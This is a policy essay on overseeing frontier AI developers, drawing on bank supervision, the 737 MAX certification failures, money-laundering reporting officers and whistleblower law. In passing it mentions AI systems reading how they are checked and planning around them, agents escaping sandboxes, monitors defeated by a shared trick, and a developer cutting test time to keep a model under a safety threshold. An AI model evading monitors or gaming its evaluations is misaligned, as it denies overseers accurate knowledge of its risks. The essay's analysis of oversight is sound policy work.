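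Yet *Salmonella* in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the rule came in. A poor plan may still make a plant's managers pay attention to a hazard they had ignored. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these figures only compare before and after, so something else could have caused the improvement. The same doubt applies in Massachusetts, which credited its planning law with at least part of a 41 per cent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999, along with a steep drop in emissions. Many other New England states also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average, without comparable laws.

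A better test compares plants under such laws with plants elsewhere. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, did this for the planning laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Total releases of toxic chemicals, measured in pounds, fell further at plants under the laws than at the others, and those plants were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

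Bennear's study is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do, even when the law sets no target. But it relies on releases that the plants themselves reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a weakness that matters for AI. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that when regulators get better at monitoring pollution, reported releases may go up or down, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects checks may start reporting honestly and so appear to pollute more. Similarly, a rise in incident reports under SB 53 might mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become more candid, and officials could not tell which from the number alone.

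Toxic chemicals are also an unusually favourable case, because wasted chemicals cost money and a plant that studied its processes could often find a change that paid for itself. In one survey in Massachusetts, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, although the law didn't require them to. Some safety work at an AI developer also pays for itself, such as fixing security flaws in a product, but delaying a profitable model does not.

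In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied what makes firms keep such promises. Their sample was American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had committed to finding and disclosing their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had poor compliance records. They also followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

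The last finding is awkward for governments that get promises by threatening companies. Anthropic made several new commitments after the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, and this finding suggests officials should check them more carefully than promises the company made freely. The study isn't conclusive, because regulators don't choose at random whom to threaten and may threaten the firms that were least likely to cooperate anyway. The finding about poor compliers is also a warning, because the careless developers who are the main reason for having a law are the least likely to regulate themselves well.

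Cosmetic compliance is therefore a danger of planning laws, but it is not inevitable. These laws seem to work best when firms gain something from the plan or when somebody competent is watching. SB 53 gives California's officials reports but no power to inspect developers and check whether the reports are true. The Commission can ask for documents and test models itself, but its staff would need enough expertise to recognise a bad hazard analysis, which most inspectors in America's meat plants lacked.

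## Should government supervisors follow a developer's safety work continuously?

A bank's published accounts list its loans but don't show how carefully its staff checked the borrowers, so American regulators send examiners into the bank to find out. They call this work supervision, and some researchers think governments should supervise AI developers the same way.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as two combined powers. The first is to get non-public information outside a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at any level. The second is discretion over how to act on that information, from giving informal advice to delaying a product.

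How much government supervisors learn depends on how the government uses them. Supervision is continuous if information reaches officials all year rather than only at an annual inspection. It is dedicated if the same people concentrate on one company long enough to learn, for example, which of its managers tend to be too optimistic. The European Commission already has much of the legal authority it would need to supervise developers, but continuous and dedicated supervision would also require staff who use that authority week after week.

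### What supervisors can see that rules miss

Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing the way an environmental official can measure the smoke from a factory. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that bank rules therefore rely on stand-ins, such as the amount of shareholders' money a bank must hold to absorb losses. A bank can satisfy the stand-in and still become riskier. Under early international rules, a bank had to hold this money against a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year. Soon a high percentage of these promises lasted just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed it and wrote about it.

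AI rules also rely on proxy measures. SB 53's main duties depend partly on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model, so a developer could plan a training run that stays just below the threshold. A safety framework that requires expensive safeguards above a certain test score gives staff a reason to prefer tests that produce lower scores. A supervisor who talks to the testers every month has a fair chance of noticing such behavior.

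But AI supervisors would have less guidance than bank supervisors do. Tarullo argues that bank supervisors' job is to protect a balance between more lending and fewer failures that policymakers have already struck and written into detailed rules. No legislature has decided how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable in return for better AI models. AI supervisors would have to decide much of this themselves, as bank supervisors did in the 1960s, when they had few rules. Wills sees the shortage of settled rules as a reason to supervise, because officials can learn about the technology before they write rigid requirements for it. The shortage would also leave a great deal to the judgement of a few officials.

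Wills accepts that this is dangerous. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation would work, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. There is a good case that frontier AI meets the first two conditions, because voluntary agreements don't bind unwilling developers and planning laws work poorly without competent monitoring. It is harder to say whether it meets the third, and most of the evidence comes from bank supervision.

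### A year with one developer

Wills would begin with a law that forbids companies from doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach would suit supervision because much of what a supervisor needs to understand, such as who can overrule the testers, is a feature of the company and outlasts any one model.

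Suppose a government assigns 20 people to supervise a developer. In January they plan their year and agree on what the developer will send them. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading these takes up most of the supervisors' time. The developer might send a weekly list of training runs and a monthly account of the tests it ran, the tests it dropped and how its employees used unreleased models. Its monitoring systems could also send serious alerts to the supervisors automatically. In the replay of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's newer monitoring raised an alert. A similar alert at the time of the break-in would have let officials warn Hugging Face themselves, while a quarterly summary would have reached them far too late.

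The supervisors also meet the heads of capability testing, alignment and security every few weeks, and the board's safety committee a few times a year. They ask how managers became comfortable with a particular decision, which is a good way to find out whether anyone objected.

In the spring the team reviews how the developer manages risk. Bank supervisors usually start with this kind of review and leave the bank responsible for the risk itself. The AI supervisors might pick one worrying test result and trace it from the tester's notes to the final release decision, to see whether accounts of it became less worrying as they passed up to senior staff.

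In May, the developer's newest model scores lower than its predecessor on cyberattacks, just below the threshold for stricter safeguards, despite being better at nearly everything else. The result looks wrong, although it could be genuine because models do sometimes lose a skill. The supervisors open a deeper examination. They interview the testers, read the logs and ask for a new test on a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse requests. They find that someone had cut the time allowed for each task.

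A bank examination of this kind takes a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre by Michael Hsu, a former head of one of America's bank regulators. That is slow for AI. If a major model comes out about every 110 days, as the source cited by Gomez and colleagues estimated, one examination would take up roughly 40 to 75 per cent of the time between releases. Hsu recommends that bank supervisors leave checklist items to automated monitoring, follow ordinary risks through the bank's own reports and audits, and save full examinations for the most serious problems. An AI supervisor would have little choice but to do the same.

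The supervisors can now advise the developer to restore the old time limit and explain the change in writing. They can delay the release until the new test is finished. If the model turns out to be above the threshold and the developer still wants to launch it without the stricter safeguards, they can prohibit the launch. Wills would also let supervisors revoke a developer's licence in extreme cases.

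The milder measures matter because a supervisor with only severe penalties may be reluctant to use them. In the nineteenth century, the Comptroller of the Currency, who oversaw America's national banks, could close a bank that broke the law but had few other penalties. Closing a bank also cut off credit to its customers, so the Comptroller sometimes let violations pass. In 1966 Congress gave regulators the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices and to remove bank officials, and in 1978 it added fines. Regulators now also rate banks from 1 to 5, and a bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance. An AI supervisor who could only ban a model would probably overlook many faults that deserved a milder penalty.

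### Bank teams and resident inspectors

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had dedicated teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks and related businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and keeps resident inspectors in offices at America's nuclear power plants.

Physical presence matters more at a nuclear plant than at a bank because more of the danger is physical. An inspector who walks through the plant can see a leaking pipe or a tired control room crew that no report mentions. A bank's dangers are mostly in contracts, models and accounts, which supervisors can read anywhere. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) still tends to put permanent staff in large banks, while British regulators tend not to. Presence may also help at banks. Kandrac and Schlusche found in a natural experiment, which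 Tarullo cites, that on-site examination made supervision more effective.

AI developers are closer to banks in this respect, because supervisors could read test results and monitoring alerts from a government office. They would need to visit to work on the trained model itself, which should not leave the building, and probably to conduct some interviews. A desk at the developer would also make it easier for unhappy employees to approach supervisors, though some employees might prefer to talk where their managers can't see them.

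Dedicated teams know one company well but can know too little about the others. According to the Systemic Risk Centre essay, supervisory teams applied different standards before the 2008 financial crisis, and many believed that the bank they supervised was above average. Regulators responded with more "horizontal" work, in which specialists examine the same issue at several banks. Hsu (2024), in *Evolving Bank Supervision*, calls the combination of dedicated teams and horizontal specialists a "team of teams". In AI, the specialists could compare how each developer tests whether its models can fool their monitors. A method that looked sensible at one company might look weak compared with its rivals' methods.

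Some dangers also build up across companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes addressing correlated risks from developers' internally used models with stress tests and buffers like those financial regulators introduced after 2008. For example, if five developers all relied on the same kind of monitoring, a trick that defeated it at one would defeat it at all five. Five teams, each dedicated to one developer, could miss this shared weakness and report that their developer followed normal practice.

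### Does more attention make banks safer?

The effects of supervision are hard to measure because regulators give the most attention to the largest and most troubled banks. A simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks could make supervision look like the cause of the trouble.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that rank lower in their own districts because their neighbours are bigger. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that close supervision doesn't have to hold an industry back. However, the study measured the effect of extra attention in a system that already had rules, trained examiners and legal penalties,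 and an AI supervisor would have to build most of these from scratch.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors were tougher under identical rules, and banks were more likely to fail where state supervisors were more lenient by comparison. The results of a law that creates an AI supervisor will therefore depend on who does the work and what their agency encourages, as well as on its rules.

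Tarullo reviews the wider research and concludes that supervision has made banks safer overall, though the studies cover different questions and their findings don't all agree. Many of the researchers worked for the regulators, which gave them access to confidential ratings but is also a reason for some caution. Tarullo doubts that supervision is effective enough to catch a serious weakness at a bank that is following the rules.

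In 2024, Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, defended supervision by pointing out that banks were largely unaffected when the crypto market lost $2 trillion in value in 2022 and when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and other industries in 2024. He credited years of pressure from supervisors. That pressure may well have helped, but two crises are weak evidence, and Hsu was describing his own agency's work.

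### How Silicon Valley Bank failed under supervision

The Federal Reserve was supervising Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) when the bank collapsed in March 2023, the third-largest bank failure in American history. The Federal Reserve later published many of its confidential letters to the bank, so outsiders can see what the supervisors knew.

SVB had quadrupled in size within a few years and mostly served start-ups and technology companies. Deposits made up a little over 80 per cent of its liabilities. Of those deposits, 94 per cent had no government insurance, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried. The bank had put much of that money into long-dated bonds backed by the US government, which were safe from default but lost value as interest rates rose in 2022.

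The rules allowed a bank of SVB's size to leave these losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds. SVB reported $15 billion in equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day.

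Two days was too short for any supervisor to rescue the bank, but the warning signs had been there for months. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. It gave up its protection against rising interest rates while rates were rising. When its models produced bad results, it changed their assumptions instead of its practices, much as the hypothetical developer changed its cyber test. The supervisors did not respond quickly and forcefully. A Federal Reserve model in Washington had also pointed to a possible shortage of cash, but nobody followed up.

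Tarullo finds that the supervisors concentrated almost entirely on SVB's process for managing that risk and paid too little attention to the bank's actual position. AI supervisors could easily make the same mistake, because reviewing a developer's committees and procedures is cheaper and takes less technical skill than testing its models. They could then miss a dangerous model that the developer had approved through a well-documented process.

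Tarullo, a governor of the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, thinks supervisors' career incentives make such failures likely to recur. Senior officials can't watch what every supervisor does, so they issue lists of priorities. Supervisors protect their careers by working through the list. Neglecting it to pursue an unusual worry may annoy superiors straight away, while the bank will probably not fail for years, if it ever does. Most of the many supervisors Tarullo has asked about this gave similar answers, although he admits that his survey was unscientific.

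A government supervisor's list of AI risks would probably start with biological and cyber misuse, which developers already test for. A supervisor who spent the summer studying a strange pattern in how AI agents pass messages to one another would be taking a career risk.

SVB shouldn't count too heavily against supervision, though. American law requires an official inquiry when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, but nobody investigates a bank that supervisors helped avoid trouble. Hindsight also makes earlier decisions look worse than they did at the time. Still, two other large banks, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed within two months of SVB, and reviewers found that supervisors had been slow to act at both.

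### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, or to share their outlook. Supervisors are especially vulnerable to capture because they meet the same people for years, have wide discretion and do most of their work in secret.

The evidence that supervisors go easy on banks because they hope to work for them is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that future jobs explained state supervisors' leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in a study that Tarullo cites, concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their knowledge of complicated rules, which gives supervisors a reason to be good at their jobs. Tarullo adds that a bank would presumably want to hire the most rigorous people it could find.

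This is less reassuring for AI. Wills warns that capture is a particular danger when companies can pay far more than the government, as AI developers can. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that people with the right skills have often worked for a developer or will one day. A supervisor who expects to need a job from one of five companies has more reason to avoid antagonizing them than one who could work for any of several thousand banks.

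Capture can also happen when supervisors aren't seeking a job at the company. Supervisors who spend every week with a company's staff learn to see its problems as the staff do, and may come to find its explanations natural. At an AI developer, those staff would often be safety researchers whom the supervisors admire and whose aims they share, which might make them harder to challenge than bankers.

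Regulators have tried several remedies. The OCC rotates many of its examiners and limits how long they can hold a post. Some agencies make supervisors wait before taking a job at a company they oversaw. Horizontal examinations, in which specialists look at several companies, also help because those specialists are less likely to believe that one company is special. Agencies can review each other's work or appoint someone to argue against a team's conclusions.

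Most of these safeguards against capture have greater drawbacks in a small industry. OCC examiners need five years or more to qualify, and those who lead teams at large banks have worked at the OCC for an average of 29 years. An agency that moved AI supervisors every few years would keep losing knowledge, and with only five developers, each move would send someone who knows one company's secrets to supervise a rival. A long waiting period would deter many of the people the agency most needs to hire. Horizontal examinations look like the best option because they both reduce capture and find weaknesses.

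Politicians can also pressure supervisors. In January 2006 American regulators proposed guidance to make banks more careful about lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that this would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on such loans. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners become stricter after a crisis and more permissive in good times. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure whenever the country seemed likely to lose its lead over a rival because a model was delayed.

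### Unfair decisions and political control

Supervisors can also be too harsh, or harsh to the wrong company. A bank that thinks its supervisors have gone too far can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but the public rarely finds out when supervisors have been too soft. Tarullo shows that supervisors can be both too harsh and too soft with the same bank, as when they insist on a particular form of paperwork and miss the risk that eventually ruins the bank.

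It helps if the agency gives reasons in writing, lets companies appeal, sets deadlines for decisions and records who approved or rejected a supervisor's recommendation. After the 2023 bank failures, the US Government Accountability Office suggested a clearer process for raising concerns to senior officials. A written record protects a developer from a supervisor with a grudge, and protects a supervisor whose superiors would rather not hear their concerns.

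Giving supervisors a narrower mandate is riskier. In October 2025 the OCC and another bank regulator proposed focusing on practices likely to cause material financial harm. Tarullo believes this would neglect weak risk management that has not yet produced losses. A similar mandate could be worse for AI, because the harms that matter most have not happened yet, and a developer could argue that the supervisor could not cite any material harm.

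Procedures offer limited protection against a government that wants to use supervision for its own ends. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed how quickly officials can use a legal power against a company that has annoyed them, and supervisors would know much more about the company than the Department did. The usual remedy is to make supervisors independent of politicians, which is becoming harder in the United States. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to most independent agencies, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve.

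The president could probably dismiss the head of a new American AI supervisor at will, and might use this power to protect a favoured developer or harass a critic. Supervision could also weaken after a change of government. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut its supervisory staff by 30 per cent. When a rule is relaxed, the change is published, but supervisors can become more lenient without telling anyone, which Tarullo describes as a kind of "stealth deregulation".

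Inquiries after serious incidents would make supervisors' failures harder to hide. The official inquiry into a bank failure covers what the supervisors did as well as what the bank did. A duty to hold similar inquiries into AI incidents would give supervisors and their political superiors a reason to think about how their decisions will look later, though it would not prevent the first failure.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

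A supervisor who can see a developer's most sensitive material is an obvious target for spies. Wills lists this risk among the main drawbacks of supervision. A thief who copied a trained model could run it without the developer's safeguards.

The simplest protection is for supervisors to work on the model at the developer's premises, on the developer's machines, and take away only their conclusions. They rarely need the developer's training methods, which are valuable to competitors and less useful than test results for judging danger. They may need conversations between customers and the model, but the developer can remove names first.

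Supervisors who follow a developer's safety work continuously depend on the developer's equipment and on what it chooses to show them. *Who Can Say No?* raises this problem, and bank supervisors have it too. Finance companies must make their employees use company systems for business messages so that officials can read them later, but traders can still talk in person. Supervisors could reduce this dependence by running some tests of their own, choosing at random which logs to read, and interviewing junior staff without a manager in the room.

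Companies tell supervisors more if they trust them to keep it confidential, but the public then can't judge whether the supervisors do their job well. Tarullo thinks a rule requiring publication might push supervisors towards informal conversations that leave no record. Publishing a short report, without the technical details, some months after each examination seems a reasonable compromise.

### What it would cost

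Assigning 20 supervisors to each of five developers would take 100 people. If each person costs $400,000 a year, including salary, benefits, travel and support, the total is $40 million a year, or $8 million per developer. That rate is more than most civil servants cost. At $1 million a person, which is closer to what the best researchers earn in industry, the total would be $100 million a year. Computing for independent tests would be extra, as would specialists who compare the developers.

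The lower figure is four times the budget of the US government's testing centre, but only a thousandth of the revenue of a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The developers could pay it through fees, as many banks do for their supervisors. Fees would also make it harder for a legislature to cut the agency's funding whenever a company complained.

So the expense is easy to justify if supervision prevents even one serious incident. Finding a hundred suitable people is harder. They need to understand frontier models well enough to distrust a convenient test result, and be stubborn enough to say so to people who may know more than they do. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public, with real authority over important decisions, will attract some who could earn more elsewhere. It will probably attract some, but perhaps not a hundred at once.

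Tarullo suggests that AI might relieve the shortage in bank supervision. A model could read everything a bank sends, flag odd patterns and raise awkward questions that human examiners might avoid for fear of hurting their careers. An AI supervisor could use AI in the same way, but the strongest models come from the companies it would be supervising. *Who Can Say No?* also warns that an AI system, unlike a bank's accounts, can read how it is being checked and plan around it. Supervisors would at least want to avoid using a developer's own model to examine that developer.

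A government could reasonably start smaller, with one team of 20 for the two or three most capable developers and a few specialists who look at all of them. It could begin with reports, interviews and the power to delay a release for a short fixed period, and add people as it found qualified ones. A small team would miss things that a full one would catch. But a large team of inexperienced people might be worse, because they would probably rely on a checklist, and the developer would soon learn what was on it.

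## Can safety staff answer to both their employer and the government?

A government that cannot find enough people to supervise AI developers might rely on the developers' own employees, who already know the models. It could authorise employees to certify models on its behalf, give one of them a personal legal duty to report danger, or protect any who talk to officials. Aircraft makers and banks have worked under similar arrangements for years. In all of these arrangements, employees answer in part to the government, while the company still pays them and decides their promotions.

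### How Boeing's engineers came to sign for the regulator

Under delegated approval, a regulator authorises a company's own employees to certify compliance on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on it because a new airliner involves far more drawings, tests and calculations than FAA staff could check. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that bringing the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

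For a new aircraft design, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on certification plans, which list the regulations that apply and the tests or analyses that will show the aircraft meets them. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the manufacturer. For a delegated item, such as the strength of a cargo door latch, an authorised engineer at the manufacturer examines the evidence and signs a form stating that the latch complies. The FAA still issues the certificate for the whole design, but it usually relies on the engineer's signature for that item.

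The FAA used to choose these engineers individually, and they reported to its own specialists. In 2005 it created a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, which authorises a company instead of a person. The company picks the engineers, and they report to company managers. Boeing joined in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had a little over 40.

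### Undue pressure and the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Boeing made the MCAS software considerably more powerful during development, and the inspector general found that FAA engineers didn't fully understand the software until after the first crash.

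In its September 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing engineers authorised to act for the regulator. Of those who took part, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey asked about perceptions and was not limited to people working on the MAX, so it cannot show that pressure caused the crashes, but it does show that some engineers were afraid to report interference with their work for the regulator.

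The committee also found that authorised engineers sometimes knew important things that the FAA did not. In a 2012 simulator session, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the authorised engineers knew about the session, but nobody told the FAA. These engineers worked on Boeing's schedule, among Boeing colleagues, and may have seen the result as a design problem for Boeing to solve, so their silence does not necessarily mean they had given in to a threat.

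An engineer who did go to the FAA could not count on its support. The committee described disputes, including one over lightning protection on the 787, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical staff.

### What Congress changed, and what happened next

Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the people who do the delegated work. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA approves each member of a manufacturer's unit and assigns its own specialists to advise them. Members may talk to the FAA directly. A manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate on critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, and it extends federal whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

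In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had improved its unit by reorganising it to give ordinary managers less influence. But the panel found that the new structure still allowed retaliation, particularly in decisions about pay and who would be laid off first. The month before, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA had put more of its own inspectors into Boeing's factories.

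In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations around the time of that accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The law against interference was almost three years old when this allegedly happened. But the member apparently refused, and the FAA found out. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that individual new aircraft need before delivery, with the two alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over that work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

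An honest delegate at an AI developer could do a good job of certifying that the testers had run every dangerous-capability test in the safety framework, on the right version of the model and with enough time for each task. Certifying that the model was safe to release would be much harder, because no official standard defines a safe model the way aviation rules define an adequate latch. For instance, a delegate could hardly have certified that Astra was safe to release when OpenAI's own cyber tests were inconclusive.

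The FAA also had, at least in principle, experienced engineers of its own who could tell when a delegate was wrong. A government that delegates because it lacks expertise would have trouble noticing such mistakes. So delegated approval fits AI best for narrow, checkable facts, and it is a poor substitute for hiring supervisors because it needs a competent regulator to check the delegates.

### An officer who commits a crime by keeping quiet

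A British bank must appoint a money laundering reporting officer, a senior employee who receives staff reports of suspected money laundering and decides whether to pass them to the government. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, must approve the appointment. Its rules require the bank to give the officer enough authority, independence, resources and access to information to do the job.

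The duty comes from the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. An employee who knows or suspects that somebody is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to suspect it, must tell the officer. The officer, not the chief executive, then decides whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. If the employee's report gives the officer knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for suspicion, the officer must report to the agency as soon as practicable, even without proof. Failing to do so is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

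Several rules protect the officer. A report made under the Act doesn't count as a breach of confidentiality, whatever the officer's contract says, and people who report in good faith are shielded from civil claims. Ordinary employment law protects whistleblowers from dismissal, and the bank has to notify the FCA when an approved officer leaves. Perhaps the best protection is the threat of prison for failing to report. The officer can truthfully tell an angry manager that they have no choice, and the manager knows that a replacement would be under the same duty.

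The regulator also punishes officers who do the job badly. In 2016 the FCA fined Sonali Bank's British business £3.25 million for weak controls. It also fined the bank's former reporting officer £17,900 and banned him from holding such a role again.

Personal liability encourages officers to report too much, because they risk prison for leaving out a report that mattered and face no comparable penalty for sending in a useless one. Britain's banks and other regulated businesses file more than 850,000 suspicious activity reports a year, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 2019 that too many were of little use to investigators.

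An AI developer could have two versions of this officer. One would report customers, such as an account holder who seems to be trying to build a biological weapon. Banks do something very similar, and the company would usually be happy to help catch the person. The other would report the developer's own models and decisions, and would have to tell the government if, for instance, an agent escaped its sandbox, a model crossed a threshold in the safety framework, or executives overruled a warning from the testers, much as Braithwaite's compliance director would have had to.

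The second version would be far more demanding for the officer, who would have to report colleagues and superiors, sometimes over a decision worth billions of dollars, whereas a bank's officer mostly reports strangers. The trigger would also need to be more definite than suspicion, because being suspicious of models is a routine part of a safety researcher's job. A better rule would list events that the officer must report within a fixed time, and would also require the officer to report anything else of similar seriousness.

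Such an officer could have helped at OpenAI. Twenty Democratic members of the House wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter cites the New York Times for the claim that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the warning went no further than people who had a reason to set it aside. An officer who received it would have had to decide whether to tell the government, with the risk of a prison sentence in mind.

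### Who may tell whom about what

Whistleblower laws protect employees who choose to report but don't require anyone to report. Each law sets its own limits on what employees can report and to whom. California's SB 53 includes such protections alongside its duties for developers. The European Union extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with sponsors from both parties, but it is still a bill.

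| | California: SB 53 | European Union: directive and AI Act | United States: pending bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Actual or potential breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
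| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The company's internal channel, public authorities including the Commission's AI Office, and in limited circumstances the public | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |
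| **Status** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not passed |

SB 53 is the narrowest, covering a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in would have had to argue that it was a sign of something much worse. The law's definition of a protected employee also leaves out some staff, such as an engineer on a product team who stumbles on a danger. For the employees it covers, though, SB 53 usefully requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors on the reports every quarter.

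The federal bill would protect far more people and warnings. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the bill's most important feature is its reference to "substantial and specific" danger, because many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal. It notes that federal law has used the phrase for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that employees would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. An employee who won a case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to send these disputes to private arbitration.

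Europe's directive is the only one of the three that can protect a public disclosure, for instance when there is an imminent danger to the public or the authorities have failed to act. But it generally protects only reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who is worried about a reckless decision has to find a law it might break. It also relies on the courts of EU member states to deal with retaliation, and most frontier models come from companies in California, so an engineer dismissed in San Francisco might struggle to use it.

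All three laws require the employer to explain a dismissal. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. The federal bill uses the same standard, taken from the aviation whistleblower law. Employees need this protection because companies rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation.

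The bill's future is uncertain. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

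Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a separate House package would replace state laws on frontier safety, including California's SB 53, with federal ones. In November, one of the package's Democratic authors was reworking the safety bill to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Employees could lose protections if Congress replaced SB 53 with a law that didn't protect them.

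### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on keeping models "monitorable". Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. A model that did more of its thinking internally might be more capable, but it would be harder to check.

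The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal story, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that developers should avoid such designs. Balesni shared it on an internal OpenAI channel and then helped write a similar one. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help.

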